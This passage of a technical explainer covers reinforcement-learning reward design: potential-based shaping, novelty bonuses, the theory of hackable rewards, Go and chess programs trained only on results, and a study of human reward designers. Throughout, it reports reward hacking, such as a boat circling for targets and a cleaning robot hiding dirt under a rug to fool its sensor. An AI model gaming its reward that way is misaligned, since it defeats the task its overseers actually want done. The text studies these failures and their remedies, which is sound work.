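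The targets were the boat agent's only reward, whereas the bicycle agent also had a reward for reaching the goal. That reward described the task correctly and would have remained if Randløv and Alstrøm had removed their hint. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind describe the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which makes the case sound like the bicycle's. Their description is reasonable from the game designers' side, because the designers presumably placed the targets to draw players along the course, and the targets are hints for a player who already wants to win the race. The flipped brick, by Popov and colleagues' account, belongs with the bicycle, since its fault lay in a hint.

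OpenAI suggested replacing or supplementing the score. The agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom try to finish the race, or people could rate its attempts, and very few ratings might have been enough. Researchers could also train an agent on many racing games so that it infers that finishing usually matters. OpenAI warned that this could go wrong too, because an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where the consequences are worse.

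### Adding hints without changing the best policy

The repair for the bicycle is to take away as much for a step back as the agent earns for a step forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule, potential-based shaping, which Dai and Walter used in their two-state problem. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

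F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps, discounting each one in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₀₊₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

where s₀₊₁ is simply s₁. The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the next contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and every later potential except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and what remains is

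γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as N grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. No policy can change where it started, so the hints shift every policy's return by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, and a policy that was within 2 points of it is still within 2 points.

The argument also holds for each decision. Let Q(s, a) be the highest return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. With the hints, this value becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, so the action with the highest value does not change.

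For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal. Without discounting, this gives the last row of the table: +1 for a step closer, −1 for a step away and 0 for a lap. With γ = 0.99, moving from ten steps away to nine earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and moving back loses 0.90, so going back and forth still earns a little. But the discounted hints from doing this forever add up to exactly 10, as do those from riding straight to the goal. The two rides therefore differ only by the reward for arriving, as they did without the hints.

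Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to added rewards that were not potential-based. In one, a football-playing robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. A potential that was higher when the robot touched the ball would have penalised it each time it broke contact. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later gave the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

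### Limits of the theorem

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish when an episode ends after a modest number of steps, and the agent can influence the state in which it ends. Suppose there is no discounting and the bicycle's episode also ends when it falls over. On one route, the bicycle reaches the goal in four attempts out of ten and otherwise falls at the start. On another, it always falls one step short of the goal. With the arrival reward alone, the two routes have average returns of 4 and 0. Adding the hints raises the averages to 8 and 9, so the route that never reaches the goal now has the higher average.

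Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, credit Grzes (2017) with the standard fix, which is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, however it ends. The hints then add up to 10 on both routes, and the averages become 14 and 10.

But with this fix, an agent that has not yet learned to expect later rewards may well learn to fall over. Falling over at the start moves the bicycle from a potential of −10 to 0, which earns 10 points at once. Riding towards the goal earns the same 10 points in hints, but only 1 per step.

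The designer can add 10 to the potential of every state except the final one, so that the bicycle starts at 0. Falling at the start then earns nothing, but the last step to the goal brings a penalty of 9 alongside the arrival reward of 10. The two versions are interchangeable in theory, since their returns differ by the same amount for every policy, but they encourage different mistakes early in training. The theorem is about the returns of complete policies and does not guarantee that a half-trained agent is moving toward the best one.

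In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several learning algorithms, an agent that receives these hints makes the same updates throughout learning as one that instead takes its initial value estimates from the potential. This result fits the textbook advice to put knowledge about how to do a task into the initial estimates and not into the reward. It also explains why the hints are safe, since training can correct a bad initial estimate but does not remove a reward for circling.

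The designer still has to find a useful potential. The ideal one is the highest return the agent can expect from each state, because the agent can then choose the best action from the hints alone. But a designer who knew those numbers would already have solved the task, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates. On a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time, they divided the number of squares to the goal by 0.8 and used the negative of the result as the potential. When the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on how many it had collected so far. Forbes and colleagues report that such a potential made the agent learn to reach a series of goals faster.

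Some knowledge is hard to express as scores for states. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states. If the expert gives that action a score of 1 in both, the difference between the scores is zero, so the agent gets no extra reward for following the advice when it moves from one state to the other. They had the agent learn a potential from the expert's hint during training, and on the 20-by-20 grid it learned faster than without the hint. However, according to Forbes and colleagues, later work showed that the method does not always preserve the best policy.

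Finally, potential-based hints cannot fix a wrong base reward, because the theorem shows that they preserve whatever policy was best under it, even an unwanted one. Suppose OpenAI had given the boat a potential that rose with its progress round the course. Each circle of the lagoon would have started and ended in the same place, so the hints would have favoured neither circling nor racing in the long run. The targets would still have made circling the better choice.

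### Taking the bonus back

A novelty bonus is also a hint, but it does not fit the original theorem because it depends on what the agent has seen before, not just on the current state. Forbes and colleagues give the agent the bonuses as usual, then subtract their total at the last step of the episode, so the return is the same as it would be without them. They point out that the delay is useful because the agent explores during the long time it takes to learn that the bonuses don't add to its return.

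Because of discounting, the final penalty that cancels a bonus must be larger than the bonus itself. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 takes a penalty of about 2.7 at the last step if the agent received the bonus a hundred steps earlier, and about 23,000 if it received it a thousand steps earlier, so the simple version looks impractical for long games. The large final penalty can also teach an agent early in training that the later parts of an episode are bad, when those are often the parts it should explore. Forbes and colleagues therefore developed a version that subtracts the average bonus at every step, and a more general method that can take each bonus back sooner.

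They proved that these methods preserve the best policy as long as a bonus does not depend on the agent's future actions. Random network distillation and most other novelty bonuses meet this condition. In two small test environments, the methods kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

Mirchandani and colleagues chose a different compromise for agents that follow written instructions, such as "put the red ball next to the green key". Their agent earns a small bonus for completing a simpler instruction that helps with the task, such as going to the red ball. It can earn each bonus only once per episode, which rules out the bicycle's loop. The method subtracts the bonuses at the end if the agent completes the whole task, but not if it fails, because that would leave a failed attempt with a return of zero and remove much of the guidance.

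The bonuses are safe only if a failed attempt that collects every one of them earns less than the slowest success. With 36 simpler instructions, each bonus must be worth less than a thirty-sixth of the discounted reward for a success at the last possible moment. The method reduced the number of attempts needed to learn several tasks, compared with an unshaped agent, but gave no benefit on one that consisted mostly of going to the right object.

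### Why a simplified reward is rarely safe

Designers often shorten a reward by leaving out things they care about less. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when this is safe. They call two reward functions hackable if changing the policy can raise the average return under one while lowering it under the other. Otherwise, an agent that improves on the shortened reward can never get worse on the full one.

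Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The table shows what cleaning each room is really worth and how many points the robot gets for it in training.

| True value (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Training reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the other two rooms, which are worth more |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
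| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more than both |

As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave out details that together matter no more than any single detail that stays in. If all the rooms are equally valuable, for example, the designer can forget one without harm, but not two.

Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot doesn't choose at random. The reward in the first row, for example, leaves out only the kitchen. One robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, so it scores 1 in training and does work worth 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. It scores 0.5 in training and does work worth 1.5, on average, so training would favour the first robot even though it does less useful work.

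Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with a finite number of states and actions, if the agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. By changing its probabilities slightly, the agent can shift those frequencies in any possible direction. If neither condition holds, some small shift will raise one return and lower the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because small shifts are still possible.

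Potential-based hints pass this test because they add the same amount to every policy's return, so they don't change how the policies rank. A reward with missing terms usually fails it. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as those that always take the same action in the same state, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always another reward that ranks the policies differently, is not constant and is still unhackable, though it may not be the simplification the designer had in mind.

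Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, whether or not any agent would ever move from one policy to the other. A dishwashing reward, for example, is hackable because it would give a low score to a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty, though an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across such a policy. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which training on a deliberately imperfect reward led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

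Yang and colleagues argue that a reward with fewer parts is harder to hack. The theorem shows that a shorter reward almost always leaves some loophole, but not how likely an agent is to find it, so a short reward could still be safer if its loopholes are hard to reach. Since designers can seldom remove every loophole, Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting which policies the agent can adopt or how hard it optimises.

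### A cleaning robot with a rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a related remedy, a penalty for particular kinds of cheating. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, where four cells contain dirt and one holds a bin. The robot can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. The true measure of success is how many units of dirt reach the bin.

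Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered every patch of dirt and the other took the dirt to the bin. Their average sensor readings were almost the same, at 24.0 and 23.9, but on the true task measure the covering policy averaged 0 and the other averaged 3.6.

Osei then trained two DQN agents on a single layout. Both earned a reward when the sensor reading rose, and potential-based shaping rewards for approaching the dirt or the bin. One also received a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended.

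| Final policy | Sensor reading | Dirt delivered to the bin | Uses of the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With the penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The agent without the penalty still hid dirt instead of removing it, even though its hints satisfied the 1999 theorem. The hints made the reward easier to find, but the reward based on the sensor was the same for hiding dirt as for removing it, and hiding it took less time.

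In this small world, every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip. The penalties account for exactly the last two cases, so the rise in the sensor reading equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalties. If a designer limited the robot to K penalties, its deliveries could fall at most K short of that rise. Osei proved this but did not train an agent with such a hard limit.

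The penalised agent's reading rose from 20 to 23, but it made only two deliveries and never used the rug, so it must have ended the episode still holding one unit of dirt. Osei's tally of one penalty is consistent with this. The tally for the other agent shows a rise of only 2, which does not match its final reading of 23.

The two agents also differed in more than the penalty. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the level of the agent without a penalty. The penalty removed the benefit of cheating, but the robot still needed examples to learn the longer route to the bin.

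## Go and chess programs rewarded only for the result of the game

Unlike the cleaning robot, which could fool its sensor, a Go program cannot make a lost game count as a win. A reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing takes one line to state and matches the true task measure exactly. It is also about as sparse as a reward can be, because it arrives only once, after about two hundred moves. Programs that learned from it have beaten the best human players, but they have also developed habits that puzzled observers. Go programs gave away points when they were safely ahead, and a chess program moved its pieces aimlessly in endgames it had already won.

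### Why one reward per game is enough

A random player almost never earns a reward in Montezuma's Revenge, but in Go it can earn one in its first game if its opponent is equally bad. Most of these programs therefore learn by self-play, in which the program plays against a copy of itself. Almost every game has a winner. In Go, the player who moves second receives compensation, usually 7.5 points, and the half point rules out ties. Chess allows draws, which normally count as 0.

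The opponent also improves at the same rate as the program. A beginner who played only against a champion would lose every game and learn nothing, since the return would never vary. Against a copy, the results stay close to even at every level of skill. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) describes a Go program of that name whose strong versions won about half their games against themselves. Self-play has much the same effect as Salimans and Chen's trick of moving the starting point back along the cliff, because the task gets harder only as the agent gets better.

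It is hard to tell from a single result which moves were good. The programs partly solve this problem by looking ahead. A neural network picks out promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, the program explores hundreds of continuations, averages the estimates and usually plays the move it explored most. The network then learns to pick out the moves that the search explored most, so it can learn from moves throughout the game, even though the reward comes only at the end.

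*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program whose network learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board, as well as the result. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the error in its ownership forecast shows where it went wrong, which the result alone does not. Without these extra predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Even with them, KataGo's main run took 4.2 million games.

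### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, then one of the world's top players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, who almost unanimously thought no human would play it. Dean (2026) reports in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, and said of the move, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He lost the game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

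A reward for playing like an expert would have counted against move 37. AlphaGo began by imitating experts' moves, but DeepMind then trained it on the results of self-play, which favoured any move that helped it win. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with move 37 at the end for correctly specified tasks and the flipped brick at the end for badly specified ones. AlphaGo's endgames don't fit neatly on that spectrum, because the moves were poor even though the task was correctly specified.

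### Points that no longer matter

*Nature* wrote in 2016 that AlphaGo "seems to be holding back its power" and sometimes plays moves that lose material (quoted in Chalkdust magazine). Some of these moves made sense, since a player who is ahead may well give up a few points to avoid a risky fight. But AlphaGo and similar programs also gave up points late in the game without gaining any safety.

Suppose a program is 10.5 points ahead near the end of a Go game. One move keeps the whole lead and another gives away three points, but the program is certain to win after either. Both moves have an expected return of 1, so the reward doesn't favour the one that keeps the whole lead, and the choice may come down to small errors in the network's estimates. Rewarding all winning paths equally also left AlphaGo free to play move 37. Similarly, language models rewarded only for correct answers can drift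 into reasoning that is unreadable or mixes languages.

Morandin and colleagues point out that the same thing happens when a program is almost certain to lose, because every move looks equally bad. AlphaGo's one defeat by Lee may be a partial example. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's play collapsed once its chance of winning dropped. It made threats that Lee could easily refute and that only lost points.

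Slack moves also make a program's strength hard to judge. During the 2016 match, a post on the Future of Life Institute website suggested that positions could look balanced to human experts while Lee's chance of winning was steadily falling. SAI later showed the problem more clearly on the small 9×9 board. It beat Oh Chimin, an amateur of professional strength, by only 2.5 points in an even game, and Morandin and colleagues suspected it of slack play from move 20. SAI played later games of the match with increasing handicaps, and it won one of the two games in which the handicap was six points.

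### Aimless moves in won endgames

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed after AlphaGo to play several games. In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user reports that Lc0 outplayed Stockfish 11, a leading conventional chess program, in the middlegame. But the user says that in won endgames it gave away pieces for nothing and made progress towards a win only when the 50-move rule was about to apply. Chess players call such aimless play shuffling. The 50-move rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

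Judged only by results, Leela played these endgames extremely well. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared its moves with databases of perfect play. The paper counted a move as a mistake only if it gave up a win or a draw, so a slow win was as good as a quick one. With 400 simulations per move, Leela made no mistakes in any of the three-piece endings. In the ending of king and queen against king and rook, it made 46 mistakes in about 1.6 million positions.

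Whether shuffling is a fault therefore depends on what people actually want from the program. In *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, a forum contributor argues that winning faster doesn't matter in chess, because the rules award nothing extra for it. Kappe (2020), in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, similarly considers Leela's results good but not its "aesthetics". But someone who studies the program's games to learn endgame technique wants the direct win, as does someone paying for the computer time.

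The reward may not be the only cause. Another contributor to the endgame thread points out that Komodo MCTS, a chess program that uses the same family of search methods, also delayed finishing won endgames. Its developers attributed this to the combination of its search and its endgame databases. A search that stops at any winning line won't necessarily find the shortest one, whatever the program learned from.

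### When delay costs the win

Because the reward is the same however a program wins, the program can also fail to win at all. In a winning position, it can often put off the win by one move without lowering its estimate of the result, and if it does so every time, it never wins. Haque and colleagues do not establish how often Leela's delays run into the 50-move rule, but a smaller experiment did produce such failures.

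In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) used a game with only two chess kings on a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by reaching the opponent's back row or capturing the other king, and the game is a draw if it lasts 180 moves, counting both sides. In one position, one move leads to a win in 11 moves, another leads to a win in 15, and all others lose. Schmidt and colleagues trained agents with several rewards and tested them against a perfect player.

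Agents with the plain reward of +1, 0 or −1 took a long time to unlearn slow moves that let the game run out. Even at the end of training, they did not resist for as long as possible in lost positions. A second reward fell linearly from +1 for an immediate win to 0 for a game that timed out, and rose from −1 to 0 in the same way for losses. Agents trained on it soon played perfectly, but Schmidt and colleagues also used this formula to score the test, which gave those agents an advantage.

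The plain reward was not wrong here, since it gave nothing extra for a draw by timeout. But agents trained on it had to learn from rare and distant timeouts what they could have learned from every game under the other reward.

### The price of a faster win

The simplest way to discourage a program from delaying a win is to discount the reward. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per move. A win in 10 moves is then worth 0.904 and a win in 30 moves 0.740, so the program gets more reward for finishing sooner. But a 90% chance of winning in 10 moves is worth 0.9 × 0.904 = 0.814, which is also more than a certain win in 30. The program would therefore risk losing one game in ten to save 20 moves, and would take the quicker route at any chance of success above 82%.

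If γ is 0.999, the program accepts a risk of only about 2% to save those 20 moves. But winning in 10 moves is then worth only 0.002 more than winning in 12. Errors in the network's estimates can easily hide a difference that small, so a discount this weak may not stop the shuffling.

Explicit bonuses have the same drawback. The forum contributor who thought speed irrelevant imagined chess scored with 1 point for a win in 100 moves, 1.1 for a win in 90 and 1.2 for a win in 80. A 90% chance of winning in 80 moves would average 1.08 points, more than a certain win in 100. If a reward includes a bonus for speed or margin, the program will accept a lower chance of winning to get it, and the size of the bonus determines how much lower.

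### A Go program rewarded for the margin

The extreme version of this approach rewards only the margin, with no bonus for winning. Go programmers had long said that this didn't work, but Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues found no published evidence, so they tested it in *Leela Zero Score* (2022). They modified Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, to maximise the score difference on a 9×9 board. Training stopped after 1.4 million games, when 40 rounds in a row had brought no improvement.

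The program learned to play sensibly but ended up far weaker than SAI, which had learned from wins and losses. The gap was about 1,500 Elo rating points, which predicts fewer than one win in 5,000 games against SAI. The program also lost 14–1 to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, although it had held a clear advantage in several of those games.

Metta's games suggest why. The program seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result later. In balanced positions, it attacked for a larger margin when it could have won narrowly, and it lost the game as a result. Its reward encouraged such gambles because a 60% chance of winning by 20 points and a 40% chance of losing by 20 gives an average margin of 4, compared with 2 for a certain win by 2 points.

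The comparison is useful because both rewards are short and arrive once per game. The margin carries more information, since it separates a narrow loss from a heavy one. That kind of grading helped the robot learning ball-in-a-cup, but here it favoured the wrong games. The evidence comes from a single run on a small board, though, and SAI differed in other ways, such as the information its network received about each position. Pasqualini and colleagues also replaced the current network only when a new one beat it in at least 55% of 400 games, so the process still selected for winning and probably made the program better at it than the reward alone would have.

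### A small bonus for points

KataGo keeps the result as the main reward and adds a smaller term for points. Wu wanted it to be more useful to people analysing their games and to play better with a handicap. The total is

±1 + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the program currently expects, b is the width of the board and c is a weight. Wu set c to 0.5 at first and to 0.4 after two days of training.

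The arctangent curve is steepest near the expected margin and flattens out on either side. On a full-size board with c at 0.4, one point more than expected adds about 0.013 to the reward. Winning instead of losing adds 2, so the extra point is worth as much as raising the chance of winning by about two thirds of a percentage point, ignoring uncertainty about the final score. Fifty extra points add only about 0.31, and no margin can add more than 0.4. The reward therefore encourages the program to pick up easy points but gives it little incentive to gamble on a huge win. The drawback is that somebody had to choose the curve and the weight. Schmidt and colleagues call the curve "ad hoc", though they add that it works well in practice.

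The bonus has not made KataGo's endgames perfect. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used an exact solver to test it on endgame puzzles. In one set, KataGo's stronger network with a short search found a winning move in 97.6% of positions, but the move with the greatest local gain in only 85%. In an easier set, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. The paper concludes that KataGo "focuses more on finding any win".

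KataGo then played against the exact solver from winning positions in the harder set and kept the win 90.8% of the time. These positions came from puzzles in which perfect play wins by only half a point, so a single mistake was enough to lose. This result gives some support to an argument in the 2016 forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*. A contributor proposed that when two moves had nearly the same chance of winning, the program should choose the one with the larger margin, because the extra points would protect it against anything it had overlooked.

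### Changing how the program plays

SAI's designers left the reward alone. Its network learns from wins and losses, but estimates the chance of winning for any number of bonus points x that a player might receive:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x))).

Here α is the player's estimated lead and β is how certain that estimate is. With β = 1 and a lead of 10 points, the chance of winning is 0.99995. A careless move that loses three points lowers it only to 0.9991, so the program barely distinguishes that move from one that keeps the lead. If the program instead subtracts 10 points from its lead, treating the game as even, the same careless move lowers the calculated chance from 0.5 to 0.05.

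The adjustment makes the program underestimate its lead, so it takes unnecessary risks. The table shows the average results of three strong versions of SAI playing White against a much weaker version on the 9×9 board.

| How SAI evaluates positions | Games won | Average margin in won games |
|---|---|---|
| With its real lead | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| Always as if the game were even | 80.8% | 31.2 points |
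| Averaged over leads from the real one down to zero, only while ahead | 95.5% | 23.5 points |

The risks lose many more games against an equal opponent. Playing Black against itself, SAI won 30% of its games with the normal evaluation and 0.5% when it always treated the game as even. With the milder averaging, used only while ahead, it still won 29.3%. The milder version gains most of the extra points against a weak opponent while losing very few additional games against a strong one.

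In a blind test, two strong amateurs looked for poor moves by the winner in 20 games won by SAI and 20 won by Leela Zero, all against the same weaker opponent. They found none in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by an average of 16.0 points and Leela Zero by 6.3. However, SAI won only 194 of the 200 games from which Morandin and colleagues drew its sample, while Leela Zero won all 200 of its games.

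Leela Chess Zero's developers also added a prediction of how much longer the game will last. The 2020 release note for Lc0 version 0.25 calls the part of the network that makes this prediction the "moves left head". The search can then prefer the shorter of two winning routes, which the developers hoped would reduce shuffling. They first had to train new networks to make the prediction, and someone still has to decide how strongly the search should favour a short game. The two other options Kappe lists are to hand the endgame to a conventional chess program or to add a small bonus for moves that look purposeful, such as winning material and advancing pawns. He had tried the bonus in an older version and called the result "semi-pleasing".

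### Ranking outcomes

Schmidt and colleagues tried to avoid choosing weights. The designer only ranks the possible outcomes, for instance a quick win above a slow win and a slow loss above a quick one. The agent's reward is then the share of recent training games that ended worse than the one it has just played. As the agent improves, quick wins become more common, so it has to win faster to earn the same reward.

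Schmidt and colleagues' ranking agent learned to play the two-king game well, though it started more slowly than the others. At first it had no earlier games to compare with, so every outcome earned the same reward and it played at random. They suggest beginning with an ordinary reward and switching to the ranking reward later. The design allows this because the network predicts outcomes, not rewards.

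With this method the designer no longer chooses weights, but the agent still trades some chance of winning for speed. Suppose half of recent games were losses, all equally bad, a quarter were slow wins and a quarter were quick wins. A slow win then earns 0.5 and a quick win 0.75, so the agent prefers trying for a quick win to a certain slow one whenever the chance of success is above two thirds. How much risk the agent accepts now depends on the recent games instead of the designer's choice, and in this example it accepts more than it did with the discount of 0.99. Schmidt and colleagues offer an optional bonus for winning, which makes a loss relatively worse, but the designer has to choose its size. In their test, the agent with the bonus learned faster at first and then got stuck for a while before it reached good play.

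## Thirty experts design the reward for one small task

Schmidt and colleagues' ranking method spares the designer from choosing weights, but most designers still choose them by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched thirty people do this for a task with only four numbers to set. Just over half submitted a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some versions of the task. Their trial-and-error approach was typical. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward this way, and seven had changed a reward because an agent had found a loophole in it.

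### A grid with food and water

The task, Hungry Thirsty, comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). Booth and colleagues' version lasts 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls across some of the paths. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating removes hunger for one step, but it works only if the agent is at the food and not thirsty. After drinking, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks again.

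The true task measure is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back.

Participants set one reward for each combination of hunger and thirst, listed here in the order [hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]. The true task measure written as a reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. This reward is succinct, and it is sparse because an agent that has never eaten gets 0 at every step.

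The participants, from four American research universities, were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train and watch agents during that time. They received $40, plus $10 if their final agent ranked in the top ten.

### Rewards that worked only when the food was close

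Every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], so participants could have entered the true task measure. Instead, 97% of them shaped their reward, and they tried an average of 4.1 different rewards each.

Shaping was reasonable to try. Singh and colleagues had tested 3,240 rewards on a version of the task in which the agent lived for 75,000 steps without a restart, and rewards that were positive when the agent was fed and 0 otherwise did very poorly. They suspected that the agent explored too little because it never received a negative reward, like the −1 per step that encourages exploration in Mountain Car. The best reward they found was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which makes being hungry and thirsty slightly worse than being only hungry. The best size for that difference was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it beat the best reward that ignored thirst. Some other rewards favoured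 not being thirsty so strongly that the agent seldom ate.

Booth and colleagues checked each participant's reward using value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy directly from the rules of the task, because a learning agent might fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. They computed one policy with the participant's reward and discount factor and another with [0, 0, 1, 1], then ran both for 100 episodes. They considered the reward valid for that placement of food and water if both policies spent the same number of steps fed.

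The first twelve participants worked on a 6×6 grid. Because they struggled, the researchers gave the others a 4×4 grid.

| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4×4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

Food and water are in opposite corners in four of the twelve possible placements. The walk from water to food takes 3 to 9 steps on the small grid and 5 to 16 on the large one. However, the bonus depended on how well the submitted agent performed, not on whether the reward was valid everywhere. The program also drew a new placement for each agent, so a participant who trained only three or four agents might never have seen the hardest placement.

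### Forgetting that rewards add up

Most of the invalid rewards had the same cause. In their spoken comments, 83% of participants ranked the four conditions by how good they seemed and turned the ranking into numbers. Participant P25 gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty and −1 to being hungry and thirsty. P25 thought that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, and so gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty.

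This is a sensible ranking of moments, but the agent maximises its total reward. It can collect the 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking, which adds up to 60 over 200 steps.

Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent makes a successful trip. It earns 0.3 on each step there, for a total of 2.7. It then eats for ten steps on average before it gets thirsty, earning 1 on each of the first nine and −0.35 on the last, for a total of 8.65. It loses 9 over the nine steps back, when it is both hungry and thirsty, and then earns 0.3 for drinking. The whole trip earns 2.65 over 29 steps, whereas staying at the water for 29 steps earns 8.7.

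Most trips fail, because the chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If the agent gets thirsty, it has to turn back unfed and loses 1 for every step of the return. Including these failures, going for food loses about 0.08 per step.

The table shows the same calculation for four rewards, as undiscounted long-run averages per step. The calculation assumes that an agent that drinks at every step never gets thirsty, and that a travelling agent turns back as soon as it gets thirsty.

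| Reward | Staying at the water | Trips to food 3 steps away | Trips to food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| True task measure: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Singh and colleagues' best: [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| P25: [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |

P23's reward favours trips when the food is close and staying put when it is far away, which agrees with Booth and colleagues' test. P25's reward scores the two behaviours almost equally at the short distance and clearly favours the wrong one at the long distance. A designer who tested either reward only with nearby food might not notice a problem.

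Lowering P25's reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.3 to 0 would not make trips to distant food worthwhile. An agent that stayed by the water would then earn 0, while one that made the trips would lose about 0.20 per step, because the penalty for thirst falls mainly on agents that leave the water. With the other three numbers fixed, the reward has to fall below about −0.32 before the long trip earns more than staying. Potential-based shaping would have avoided the problem by adding reward once when thirst ended and subtracting it when thirst returned.

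Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, explained that if the agent got a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, it would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. P23 still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state, so knowing about the problem was evidently not enough to find the right number without working it out.

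### A reward fitted to one algorithm

A designer who works by trial and error keeps whichever reward trained the best agent. That reward may do well only with the algorithm and settings used in the trials. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the data it was built from but not new data.

They tested this on 5,196 rewards for the same task, with each of the four numbers drawn from nine values between −1 and 1. For every reward they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

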